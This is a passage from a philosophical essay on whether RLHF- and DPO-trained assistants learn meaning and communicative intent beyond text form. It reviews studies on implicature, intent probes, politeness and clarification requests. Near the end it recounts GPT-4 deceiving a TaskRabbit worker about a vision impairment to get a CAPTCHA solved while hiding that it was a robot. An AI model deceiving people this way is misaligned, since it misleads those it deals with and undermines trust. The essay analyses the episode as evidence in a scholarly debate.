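But the judge has to know which answer is less violent. Let W be the facts about the world and about speakers' intents, T all the text that the judge has learned from or receives (including the principle and the prompt), and L its label. If W can influence L only through T, then

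I(W; L) ≤ I(W; T)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells us about another. This is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, and it means that the label cannot carry more information about W than the text did. A judge that has learned only from form may make some of this information easier for the assistant to use. It cannot add any information of its own about what the words refer to.

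Bender and Koller argue that form carries too little information about meaning. If they are right, labels from a judge trained only on form do not fix the problem, and if they are wrong, the assistant doesn't need to be exempt from their argument.

In practice, the judge may have learned from human feedback or be able to look things up. W then has another route to L, and the assistant gets human judgement at second hand. That shouldn't disqualify the signal, since a human rater who consults a table of boiling points also relies on someone else's measurements. But the status of a model's label then depends on how the judge was trained, which the label does not record.

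Information from outside the text is not always information about meaning. Olmo 3's preference pairs, for example, carry information about which of two models wrote a response. This is a fact about the world, but it doesn't concern what the prompt's author wanted or what the response is about.

### Verifiable rewards

One example in the 2020 paper is very close to training on code with tests. Bender and Koller treat the meaning of a Java program e as a function i from inputs to outputs, and the meaning relation J ⊆ E × I as the set of all such pairs (e, i). They imagine a language model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. Someone then asks it to execute a program. They consider this test as unfair as the one with the photographs of dogs.

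Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests. They added that the developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret them, and that the learner would then have "partial grounding in addition to the form".

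Developers who train with verifiable rewards do something very similar. Their own program interprets the tests, so the model does not need to recognize a test. For programming languages, this meets the 2020 paper's condition about as directly as possible.

In another comment on Goldberg's essay, a reader objects that a programming language is still a language, whereas grounding requires something non-linguistic. The objection is fair for English but not for Java, because Bender and Koller take the meaning of Java code to be the behaviour of the running program, which a test measures. A test still doesn't show what a physical object such as a rope is, unless the program is connected to a machine that pulls one.

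The case that training goes beyond form is weaker for other verifiable rewards. In mathematics, the model's answer is compared with one that a person or a program has worked out, so the answer key resembles a reading comprehension dataset. A reward that checks the first letters of a poem's sentences depends only on form.

### Whether web text was ever form only

The unit tests on GitHub also cause trouble for the first half of the scope argument, because GitHub was Bender and Koller's own example of form without meaning. Julian Michael, in his 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, asks what a language model has to do when it reaches a line of Java that begins

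assertEquals(f(x),

After a test calls f on x, the next thing in the file is usually the value that f returns. Predicting the next token therefore amounts to working out what the function does, and the developer does not have to tell the model that the code is a test. A less obvious clue is that programs almost always index a list with numbers within its length, which constrains what the arithmetic earlier in the program can mean. Michael doubts that the ability to notice such regularities should be called "partial grounding", since any good learner would have it.

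Ordinary web pages contain similar material. Forum users ask for help, receive advice and report that it worked. Photographs have captions, and long posts end with a "tl;dr" summary. Goldberg's own example of what makes ChatGPT special is code with comments in which a person describes what the code should do. He calls this a "form to meaning pairing", but programmers routinely write such comments, and a base model can learn from them in pretraining.

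This is awkward for Bender and Koller, because a question with an answer, or a function with a test, contains the same characters whether a developer collects it or a web crawler finds it. If such pairs go beyond form when a developer collects them, they presumably do so on the web too. GPT-3's training data were then never form only, and possibly GPT-2's were not either. If the pairs are only form on the web, collecting them does not change that, and there is no reason to count most demonstrations as more than form.

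The reply about unit tests suggests that whether the argument applies might depend on how the developer sets up the learner to treat the data. This would separate reinforcement learning from pretraining, because a reward marks which outcomes count, whereas a test in a text file is one more string to predict. It would do little to separate instruction tuning from pretraining, since both treat the data in almost the same way.

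Goldberg anticipates the objection that web text already has such examples and replies that direct instruction is easier to learn from. Hearing someone say "this is a dog" is more useful, he says, than overhearing people talk about dogs, and a higher proportion of clear examples could change a model's behaviour substantially. This is plausible, but it makes the difference between pretraining and instruction tuning one of degree, whereas Bender and Koller made a claim of principle about any amount of text. If ordinary text contains some grounding, their thesis has to become a claim about how much grounding a learner needs, and pretraining already takes language models outside the original version.

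Michael points out that programmers decide which outputs to test, so a learner may be unable to separate programmers' habits from how Java works. A model whose own code runs against tests can try something no programmer would have written and get a result, an opportunity that more web text would not provide.

### Bender's later statements

Bender has continued to apply the 2020 argument to assistants. According to the UCLA Library's announcement of her June 2023 talk, she views ChatGPT and all other language models as "nothing more than ungrounded text synthesis machines". Bender (2025), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, summarizes the 2020 paper by saying of "GPT-3 et al" that "their only input is form". That was true of GPT-3 to the extent that web text is only form. The same slides discuss data labelling as part of the "ghost work" behind AI systems, the human labour that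 companies hide. Bender is concerned there with how the workers are treated, but if their judgements are a hidden part of the system, the system also learned from those judgements.

Bender deals with human feedback most directly in her November 2024 slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), which explain layer by layer why ChatGPT seems to understand. The model estimates which words are likely next. The system design then favours continuations that are plausible and "likely to get high scores from human raters". A chat interface makes the result look like a conversation, and users imagine a mind behind it.

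This explanation includes the raters but treats them as outside the model, whereas RLHF changes the model's own next-token probabilities. After RLHF, those probabilities no longer estimate what comes next in a collection of text.

To allow for this, Bender could say that an assistant has learned which strings people score highly, but that it still learned this only from strings and scores. This is probably the best defence of the form-only premise for assistants. But Bender and Koller exempted reading comprehension systems, which also learn only from strings and labels.

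In a May 2024 talk, *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, Bender (2024) applies a different standard, asking which artefacts can recognize communicative intent. She says a sign that reads "Dogs must be carried" cannot. A calculator can to a limited extent, since it can recognize the wish to know what an expression evaluates to. So can an old-fashioned flight-booking system, within the range of actions it can take. She answers "No" for a language model used as a chatbot, such as ChatGPT.

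The calculator gets its limited yes because its designers connected expressions to appropriate operations. Instruction tuning and rewards also connect requests to appropriate responses, but through training instead of explicit programming. If an assistant reliably returns the value of an expression when asked, there needs to be a reason to deny it the same limited yes. In her slides, Bender cites work by Kopp and Krämer as a general reason for scepticism about conversational AI, which is that it does not model the other person's mind or build up meaning jointly with them, but a calculator doesn't do those things either.

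Critics of the 2020 paper do not always distinguish fine-tuned systems from those without fine-tuning. Guerzhoy takes the paper's octopus to stand for GPT-4 and Claude 3 as well as GPT-2, although the first two had extensive fine-tuning and GPT-2 had none.

### What follows if assistants are exempt

The scope argument succeeds for assistants that learn from human comparisons or from the results of running code. That does not show that they understand anything, and Goldberg does not claim that they do. He answers the complaint that the models "don't really understand language" with "Sure. They don't. So what?" When readers asked him about grounding, he said he believed that some things were grounded and others were not, but that he had no way to assess how much was grounded.

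Bender and Koller cite evidence that a model can be trained on data that goes beyond form without learning meaning from it. Niven and Kao (2019) found that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, then dropped to chance when the dataset included negated versions of the same arguments. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that BERT predicted entailment largely from how many words two sentences shared, and that it did significantly worse than chance on examples designed to defeat this shortcut. People had to understand the sentences to label both datasets, but BERT predicted the labels from form.

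A case for meaning in assistants therefore needs its own premises. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) offers some, arguing that preference fine-tuning explicitly gives a model's internal states functions that involve the world. That claim depends on a theory of what makes a state represent something. The exemptions in the 2020 paper neither supply nor rule out such a theory.

Bender and Koller grant that a system given grounding data along with form could conceivably learn meaning, but only "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". On a narrow reading, tests on Java programs would help an assistant with Java and a comparison about Everest might help it with questions about boiling points, but most of its vocabulary would be as ungrounded as before.

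Michael gives a reason to read the condition more generously. He imagines an octopus that has learned from messages alone how every colour word ranks from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of these scales refers to. When it climbs ashore, A shows it examples of both ends of each scale. It can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that it learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. In a conference chat that he quotes, Bender accepted, at least in principle, the similar idea that a learner that gets "a toe hold somewhere" can combine it with the structure of language "to get a long ways".

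If this is right, the small size of the feedback data is not an objection in itself, because the model has already learned a great deal about how words relate to one another. The comparison with Michael's octopus is imperfect, though, because the octopus sees the colours, while the model receives only a rater's judgment that one sentence about lavender is better than another.

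## Learning to recover what a speaker intends

Training on human comparisons may give an assistant what the octopus lacked, a way to form hypotheses about speakers' intents and test them. The argument would go:

1. A learner that can form and test enough hypotheses about speakers' intents can learn which intents go with which expressions.
2. An assistant's response to a request commits it to a hypothesis about what the user wants.
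3. A rater's verdict depends partly on whether that hypothesis is right.
4. Training makes responses that rest on correct hypotheses more probable.
5. Therefore training on comparisons can teach an assistant to recover what speakers intend.

Bender and Koller do not assert the first premise. They treat hypothesis testing as something the octopus would need, which leaves open whether it would be enough. But on their definition, understanding an expression just is retrieving the intent behind it, so it's hard to see what else they could ask of a hearer. (Whether an assistant has intents of its own is a separate matter.)

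A user who pastes in an essay and writes "Can you fix this?" might want the spelling corrected or the whole essay rewritten. If one response corrects the spelling and another rewrites the essay, a rater who prefers the first has chosen between two readings of "fix". In the Everest example, "100 °C" and "about 70 °C" answer the same reading of the question, so the rater's choice corrects a factual error and gives no information about intent, although the preference label looks the same as in the essay case.

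### What the rater knows

The rater usually did not write the request, so the rater also has to infer what the user meant by "fix", using only the words the model already has. The rater's verdict adds evidence of how another speaker of the language reads those words. This is still relevant to Bender and Koller's meaning relation, since a person who has spent a lifetime hearing such requests is a good judge of which intents they can evoke. The evidence gets worse when raters and users differ, for example when a specialist uses a common word in a technical sense. Raters can flag a prompt as ambiguous, as InstructGPT's contractors sometimes did, but only if they notice the ambiguity.

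The exchange with a rater also ends after one response. In conversation, a hearer who has misunderstood often finds out from the next thing the speaker says, such as "No, I only meant the commas." A rater's choice contains no such explanation, and the model cannot request one. This makes learning slower, but a learner can still learn a lot from tens of thousands of choices. With DPO on a fixed set of pairs, other models may have written both responses, in which case the rater has judged their interpretations of the prompt rather than those of the model being trained.

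I think the more serious difficulty is with the second premise.

A model can give a user a suitable response without representing what the user wanted. A network might learn that light edits get higher ratings than rewrites after "fix this", yet have no representation of the user's wish to have their spelling corrected. Bender could say that such a network has only learned which replies please people, much as the octopus learned that praise is a suitable reply to messages about nails. High ratings therefore cannot establish whether a model represents what users intend. More useful evidence comes from asking a model what a speaker meant and from looking for a representation of that intent inside the network.

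### Implicature before and after instruction tuning

If Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday and he answers "I have to work", he has declined without saying so. Linguists call this an implicature, something a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) used implicatures in an early comparison of base and fine-tuned models. They took 600 such exchanges, in which the reply implies yes or no, and gave each one two endings, "which means yes" and "which means no". A model got an exchange right if it gave the correct ending the higher probability. The researchers could not see these probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they used the answers those models wrote. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

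Without solved examples in the prompt, no base model scored above 61%. GPT-3 scored 57.7%, and five examples raised this to 68.7%. BlenderBot, which its developers had fine-tuned on conversations, stayed at about 53%. BlenderBot's situation was a little like the octopus's, since it had plenty of dialogue to learn from. But with 2.7 billion parameters, it was also much smaller than GPT-3. The better results came from models whose fine-tuning data had a separate instruction for every example. OpenAI's best models of this type scored between 71% and 82% without examples, though its smallest scored 56.5%. GPT-4 reached 86.5% when the prompt contained five examples with the reasoning written out.

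OpenAI did not publish how it trained these models, so their lead could have several causes. A cleaner comparison is between a 52-billion-parameter base model from Cohere, another AI company, and its instruction-tuned version. Without examples, the two scored almost the same, 58.5% and 60.2%. With one example, they scored 63.0% and 72.8%, and with five, 65.1% and 75.4%.

A single example probably did not teach the tuned model to understand implicatures. Ruis and colleagues suspected that the example showed the model the answer format, and they tested this by putting random labels on the examples. The scores did not fall, so the tuned model already had an advantage that its unfamiliarity with the format had hidden. The researchers ran this test on two tuned models but not on the base model, which may have needed more help with the format than five examples gave it.

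The Cohere models also differ in instruction tuning but not in training on comparisons, so the result is not direct evidence for or against the argument about raters.

### The same models at three stages

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that argument in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, which compares open models after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after DPO. In one item, someone leaving work on a Friday asks a colleague, "Are you going to the gym?" The colleague could reply that they have been slacking off and need to catch up, or could say, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes, but the first is candid and the second is a joke. The model has to explain what the speaker is doing with each reply and why someone might choose it over the other.

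GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations, and three of the researchers kept the 650 items they all approved. GPT-4.1 then compared each model's explanation with the reference and scored it out of ten. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged around 6, and models after DPO generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 chose the DPO model's explanation over the base model's in 80% to 90% of cases.

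The base models' scores suggest more ability than Ruis and colleagues found. Yu and colleagues tested newer models, asked for explanations instead of yes-or-no answers, and used a prompt designed to make base models answer helpfully. Any of these could explain the difference.

The tuned models' lead is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning trains a model to write clear, relevant explanations on request. A base model might understand the joke about Friday but lose marks by drifting into another dialogue. Giving every model the same prompt doesn't solve this, since only the tuned models have learned to respond to such prompts. The comparison between instruction tuning and DPO is more informative, because both versions already answer like assistants. GPT-4.1 also preferred the DPO version, in 55% to 92% of cases depending on the model. But DPO can also change the length and polish of answers,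 and a judge may reward those changes. Human ratings on a subset agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's, which makes an error peculiar to GPT-4.1 less likely, but people may also favor polished answers.

The difference in scores between a base model and its tuned version can therefore overstate or understate what fine-tuning taught the model about intent. If a base model explains a speaker's purpose despite the unfamiliar task, it had that ability before fine-tuning. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to infer the purpose, to keep to the format, or to answer at all.

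Developers can also give feedback on the interpretation itself. *Understand the Implication* (2025) describes training a model on implicatures. The model writes out its reasoning before giving an interpretation, and DPO trains it on both. This fits the hypothesize-and-test argument better than ordinary preference data does, because the feedback is about what a speaker meant and not just whether a reply was good.

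### Intent inside the network

Examining a model's internal activations before it writes anything also avoids the problem of answer format. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, did this for messages in which someone shares something they have made. Each message ends with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier clause shows whether the sender is proud of the birdhouse and wants to share it or wants to hear its flaws.

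Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to tell the two intents apart. He wrote eight pairs of phrasings, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that used only the words of the message scored 48%, no better than chance, while the probe reached 100% on all six instruction-tuned models he tested. It also reached 99% on the base versions of two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

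In these messages the sender more or less states the preference. In a harder version the sender says only that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or that it is going in a portfolio, which suggests a wish for scrutiny. The probe scored between 87% and 95% on the six models, but the word-based classifier scored 65%, so the intent could be partly inferred from the words alone. Kwon also checked whether the probe was just detecting warmth. A probe trained on warm messages still identified the intent in neutral ones, with 63% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on Qwen2.5-3B. Warmth therefore doesn't fully explain the probe's results, though 63% isn't far above chance.

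The models often failed to act on the sender's intent. When the sender only wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B withheld feedback 65% of the time, and two other models did so 57% and 60% of the time. The other three did so between 82% and 93% of the time. Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted raised its rate to 93%, while a vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

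Kwon then added a direction related to the intent to the activations at a late layer of Qwen2.5-3B, which raised the model's figure from 65% to 98%. This suggests that the model's replies can depend on something close to what the probe found. But the intervention was not very selective. On the two smaller Qwen models, it also removed most of the feedback that senders had explicitly requested. For a different pair of intents, wanting support and wanting a solution, random directions changed the replies about as much as the learned one.

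This is one researcher's study of a few narrow contrasts, mostly in small models, and a probe that separates two intents does not show that a model can recover whatever intent a speaker might have. But the base versions had already learned this contrast from text, which counts against the idea that models need raters to distinguish intents at all. Bender and Koller could call it another reflection of speakers' intents, but it separates messages by what their senders want, which is at least part of what a hearer has to do.

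Preference training might then mostly affect whether a model uses such information when it replies. Kwon's experiment cannot show this, because he measured replies only in tuned models. Fine-tuning may have taught some of them to offer advice whether or not anyone wanted it, or it may have reduced this tendency from a higher level in the base models.

### Politeness and the speaker's goals

The same words can tell a hearer different things depending on what the speaker is trying to do. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a model from cognitive science that makes this precise. A speaker with an opinion s chooses an utterance u by weighing information against kindness. In the simplest version,

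P(u | s, φ) ∝ exp(α · [φ · log P₀(s | u) + (1 − φ) · E₀(V | u)])

where P₀ gives the beliefs of a listener who takes u literally, and E₀(V | u) is how good that listener would expect the opinion to be. The weight φ is 1 for a speaker who cares only about informing and 0 for one who cares only about being kind, and α controls how consistently the speaker picks the best option. A more sophisticated listener works backwards:

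P(s, φ | u) ∝ P(u | s, φ) · P(s) · P(φ)

Suppose a cake deserves either one star or three, with equal probability, and the speaker can say "bad", which is true only of the one-star cake, or "not amazing", which is true of both. Let α be 1 and V be the number of stars. A speaker with φ = 1 calls the one-star cake "not amazing" a third of the time and the three-star cake "not amazing" every time, so a listener who hears those words should give the one-star cake a probability of 25%. If φ is 0.5, tact gives the speaker another reason to avoid "bad". The speaker then calls the one-star cake "not amazing" 54% of the time, and the listener's probability rises to 35%.

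Murthy and colleagues used a fuller version, in which speakers also care about how informative or kind they appear. They gave language models stories about cakes, poems and presentations, with the speaker's true opinion from one to five stars, and asked what the speaker would say. They fitted weights for the speaker's goals to the answers. In a test of commercial models on held-out data, the fitted weights had half the error of random ones (0.03 against 0.06).

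To follow the effect of preference training, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with both DPO and a reinforcement learning method. Training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasizes instruction following and truthfulness, made the models give more weight to information. Training on HH-RLHF, which contains human judgements and emphasizes harmlessness more, made them give more weight to kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and differences between the Qwen and Llama models persisted throughout.

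These results concern the speaker's side of communication. They suggest that preference data can change the goals a model attributes to a polite speaker, or at least the words it chooses for one. They don't show that a model works out what a listener will infer, since the formula can fit a model's choices without describing how it makes them. Both models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment provides no evidence about the step from base model to assistant.

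### Asking what someone meant

Besides inferring what a speaker means, people establish that they have understood each other by asking "Do you mean the spelling?", saying "I see", or repeating something to check that they heard it correctly. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called this process "grounding". This communicative grounding differs from referential grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about. Two people can establish what they both mean by "the bear" even if there is no bear.

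Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often models ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question, and acknowledge what someone has said, all of which help in recovering what a speaker intends. They used 300 conversations between people, in which one was a teacher, an emotional supporter or a persuader. At each of that person's turns, a model received the conversation so far and wrote its own version of the next message.

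In one lesson, a student says that she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks whether she means a head girl. GPT-3.5 instead congratulates her on the responsibility. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of the three acts. In the emotional support conversations, 3% of the human supporters' messages asked for clarification, and none of GPT-3.5's did.

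Shaikh and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, and tested it at ten points during instruction tuning and ten during DPO. They measured how often it used each act and how well its timing agreed with the human supporters', on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The figures below are for emotional support, and the last row shows the agreement between people.

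| | Follow-up questions: rate / agreement | Acknowledgements: rate / agreement | Clarification requests: rate / agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral after instruction tuning | 20.0% / 18 | 12.1% / 27 | 0.5% / 12 |
| Mistral after DPO | 16.0% / 15 | 19.1% / 19 | 0.9% / 10 |
| Human supporters | 27.9% / 36 | 12.9% / 30 | 3.1% / 48 |

Instruction tuning had no clear effect on agreement. During DPO, agreement fell for all three acts, and the trend across the ten checkpoints was statistically significant, although the differences in the table are small compared with their margins of error. After DPO, Mistral asked for clarification slightly more often, from a very low starting point, but less often where a person had asked for it. In a separate set of Llama 7B models trained on human feedback, both the rate and the agreement fell on average.

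The preference data probably explain this. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that people who judge one response at a time favour whatever is immediately relevant to the prompt.

The essay example shows why this could happen even if every rater had written the request. Suppose 70% of users who write "Can you fix this?" want their spelling corrected and 30% want a rewrite. A response that suits the user is worth 1, one that doesn't is worth 0, and asking first and then doing the right thing is worth 0.9, because it takes longer. Correcting the spelling straight away is worth 0.7 on average, so users would be better off on average if the assistant asked. But 70% of them would prefer the immediate correction to the question, because it is what they wanted. A reward model trained on these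 choices would score the correction above the question by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because pairwise comparisons record which response each person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

Raters who see only the first reply may value a clarifying question even less, since they never see the better answer it leads to. Shaikh and colleagues propose training reward models on whole interactions, which could reward the question for leading to that answer. It would also bring training closer to the hypothesis testing Bender and Koller had in mind, because the person who made the request could correct the model's guess.

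Telling a model to ask more questions worked poorly. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask for clarification and follow up where appropriate, its rate of follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate, and its agreement with people remained low. Its few clarification requests came at the wrong moments slightly more often than chance would predict.

These experiments used models from 2023 and conversations between crowd workers or between language teachers and their students. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used logs of people talking to assistants, including Bing Chat, to build a benchmark of 1,740 tasks. About a quarter of the tasks need no grounding act, so a model cannot do well by asking a question every time.

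## Having a communicative intent of one's own

The 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper's claim about intent was about the speaker, so an assistant's ability to work out exactly what its users want does not answer it. To have a communicative intent of its own, a model would have to want to achieve something with what it writes and, on the best-known account, to want this in a particular way.

### Grice's analysis

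Bender and Koller describe communicative intent only as what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance. The philosopher Paul Grice gave a more exact analysis in 1957. A speaker S means something by an utterance if S produces it intending

1. that a hearer H respond in a certain way, for example by believing that the hotel is on fire,
2. that H recognize that S intends this, and
3. that H respond partly because of this recognition.

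A guest who shouts "Fire!" in a hotel corridor normally has all three intentions. She wants the other guests to believe there is a fire, and she expects them to believe it because they can tell that someone is trying to inform them of it.

Having a goal is not enough. In one of Grice's examples, someone leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect him. The culprit wants to change the detective's beliefs, but the plan fails if the detective notices that anyone wants this, and nobody would say that the culprit told the detective anything. Grice added the third clause because of cases like Herod's, who shows Salome the head of John the Baptist. Herod openly wants her to believe that John is dead, but the head would convince her whatever Herod wanted. (Some later philosophers drop this clause.)

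A thing can cause a belief, or be well suited to causing one, without having any goal. Smoke in a corridor makes people believe there is a fire. Evolution has optimized the colours of many flowers to attract bees, but the flowers do not want bees to come.

### A parrot, a recording and an assistant

Suppose an owner gives a parrot a nut for saying "fire", but only when something is burning. After enough training, the rewards have optimized the parrot's calls for accuracy, and the calls give the owner true beliefs about fires. The parrot presumably wants a nut, but it need not want the owner to believe anything. If it would call just as readily to an automatic feeder in an empty house, its goal doesn't involve the owner's beliefs.

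A different reward could bring the parrot closer to Grice's speaker. If the parrot received the nut only when the owner got up to look, it might learn to call louder when the owner was asleep. It would then have a goal about a hearer's response, as the first clause requires. But the owner would still not need to recognize this goal, since a noise that startled the owner out of bed would work just as well.

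A recorded announcement that a train is cancelled has no goals, and it would play even to an empty platform. But somebody does mean something by it, because the manager who switches it on wants passengers to believe that the train is cancelled and expects them to take the announcement as the railway's attempt to tell them. If a short circuit set it off instead, passengers would form the same belief, but nobody would have told them anything.

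An assistant trained on ratings resembles the parrot in that feedback shaped its answers. As with recognizing users' intents, good ratings do not show how it arrives at those answers, because two networks could earn the same ratings in different ways. One might have learned which features of an answer raters like. Another might represent what the user does not know and choose a sentence because of what it expects the user to conclude from it. Only the second begins to look like Grice's speaker.

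Raters probably favour text that reads as if someone meant it, because they read a response as an attempt to tell them something. Sincere-sounding prose is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has communicative intent.

### The argument that outputs are meaningless

An assistant that means nothing by its sentences could still produce sentences that mean something in English. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call it "hardly controversial" that language models do this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny it:

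1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita thinks she sees an animal stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a 130 cm five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with other small children.

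In these examples, an intention determines which of the meanings that English already provides is the relevant one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. The same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and even within English a "boot" is footwear to a Canadian but may be part of a car to a Briton. Something has to connect the marks to one set of conventions, and they think it must be the producer's attitudes. It is less clear why the attitudes must be the producer's. A station's computer can assemble an announcement about a late train from a timetable without anyone having that train in mind, and passengers would still take the announcement to be meaningful.

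The attitudes required can be fairly modest, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept implicit intentions, which a speaker may be unable to put into words. Sita, for example, has one concept for the animal called a "bat" and another for the equipment. If a thought containing the first leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal. A language model could meet this standard if it had an internal state about the animal and that state led it to write "bat". Much therefore depends on whether a model's states can be about anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that they can, based on how fine-tuning selects them.

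Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their argument for the second premise with how models process text. Tokenization divides text into frequent strings of characters, which often do not match the smallest units of meaning. Each token gets a single vector, so "bat" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. The same kind of network could process proteins or the brain activity of a fish, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see nothing in it that could record that its input is language.

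The point about vectors holds only for a model's input layer. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, later layers update each token's vector using the tokens before it, so the vector for "bat" can differ depending on whether it follows "vampire" or "cricket". The problem remains when the context leaves both readings open. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that ends a paragraph about a retiring chief executive with "She left the company in a strong position." The strong position could be hers or the company's, and there may be no fact about which one the model meant.

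Another worry is that a description at this level would leave out intentions even where they exist. The blogger anotherpanacea objects in *Denotation Without Answerability* that a description of neurons firing mentions no intentions either, yet humans have them. This objection applies equally to base models and assistants.

### What fine-tuning does to the second premise

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue from how models are trained. They write that fine-tuning works much like pretraining, on more specialized data, and may use human feedback to determine the "correct" completion. They conclude that the most a model could implicitly intend is to predict a token, since models learn to predict tokens throughout training.

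This describes instruction tuning well but not RLHF, which gives the model no correct completion to predict. If a model's intentions follow from its training objective, an assistant trained with RLHF would implicitly intend to write responses that score well. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that wanting a high score, like wanting a nut, is not a wish to tell someone something. That seems right, but it is a different argument from the one they make.

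Training an assistant for reward does not settle whether it has communicative intent, because people often communicate in order to get something else. A waiter may recite the specials only to earn a tip, but he still means that there is sole today, because he earns the tip by telling the diners about the sole. A parrot that gets a nut for speaking does not have to tell anyone anything. An assistant's training objective does not determine whether it resembles the waiter or the parrot. Fine-tuning therefore removes one reason for the second premise without showing that the premise is false.

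Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remaining reason concerns how a model chooses its words. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she consults her beliefs and recommends the F train. She could phrase this in several ways, all expressing the same proposition. A model samples from a probability distribution over tokens and may give inconsistent answers if asked the same question again. Fine-tuning can reduce this inconsistency, but in the Everest example the model would still give the wrong answer about one time in six. A person who answered like that would seem to be guessing, but people can still intend to communicate something when they guess.

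If the outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text, as they might with an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence. A user who asks whether any mammals can fly and gets an answer about bats will take "bats" to mean the animals, because only that reading is relevant and likely to be true. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, likewise treats talking to a chatbot as make-believe.

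If readers only pretend that the text has meaning, that explains how they interpret it, but not why it is so often true when read this way. Nobody would learn zoology from ant trails that happened to look like English sentences, because any truth in them would be a coincidence. A model's answers are reliable when read as ordinary English because of how developers trained it, and in RLHF part of that training consisted of people reading its answers in English and judging them. The output may still lack literal meaning, but the training explains why it works as English.

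### Sub-goals that arise in context

Millière and Buckner set a higher standard for communicative intentions than Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They hold that such intentions are fairly determinate and stable, fit with the agent's other beliefs and intentions, and are often nested. For example, a philosophy professor may intend to explain an objection to utilitarianism as part of teaching her students something. Language models do badly by this standard. A model prompted to act as a scientist gives accurate information about birds, but the same model prompted to act as a conspiracy theorist claims that birds do not exist.

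They nevertheless see something similar to communicative intentions in the sub-goals that a model forms while pursuing a goal from its prompt. In their example, from OpenAI's 2023 safety tests, GPT-4 had access to TaskRabbit, a platform for hiring freelance workers. It asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to write out its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

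The lie fits Grice's analysis better than a mere goal would. An excuse about poor eyesight works only if the worker takes it as an attempt to explain the request and believes it for that reason. GPT-4's further aim of concealing that it was a robot had to stay hidden, like the aim of the person who planted the handkerchief. If the written reasoning describes real intentions, GPT-4 openly intended the worker to believe that it had poor eyesight, but concealed why.

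That condition may not hold. GPT-4 had learned from much fiction in which characters plan a lie and then tell it, and it could have followed that pattern. Researchers could test this by changing the plan and checking whether the message to the worker also changes. Millière and Buckner call the episode an anecdote about a system that outsiders could not examine, and they note that the apparent intention depended entirely on a goal humans had supplied. They suggest only that it "might challenge some versions" of the claim that models cannot form communicative intentions.

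Their reply does not depend on fine-tuning. The sub-goal came from the task and the conversation, and a base model might produce one too if given a suitable prompt. Fine-tuning presumably makes a model pursue the given goal more reliably.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A speaker in Grice's sense needs beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models have any, starting with interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Their most striking evidence comes from coding agents, assistants that can edit files and run programs. Such an agent divides a task into parts, writes code, runs tests and revises its plan when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes the code is in a certain state and wants to satisfy the user's request.

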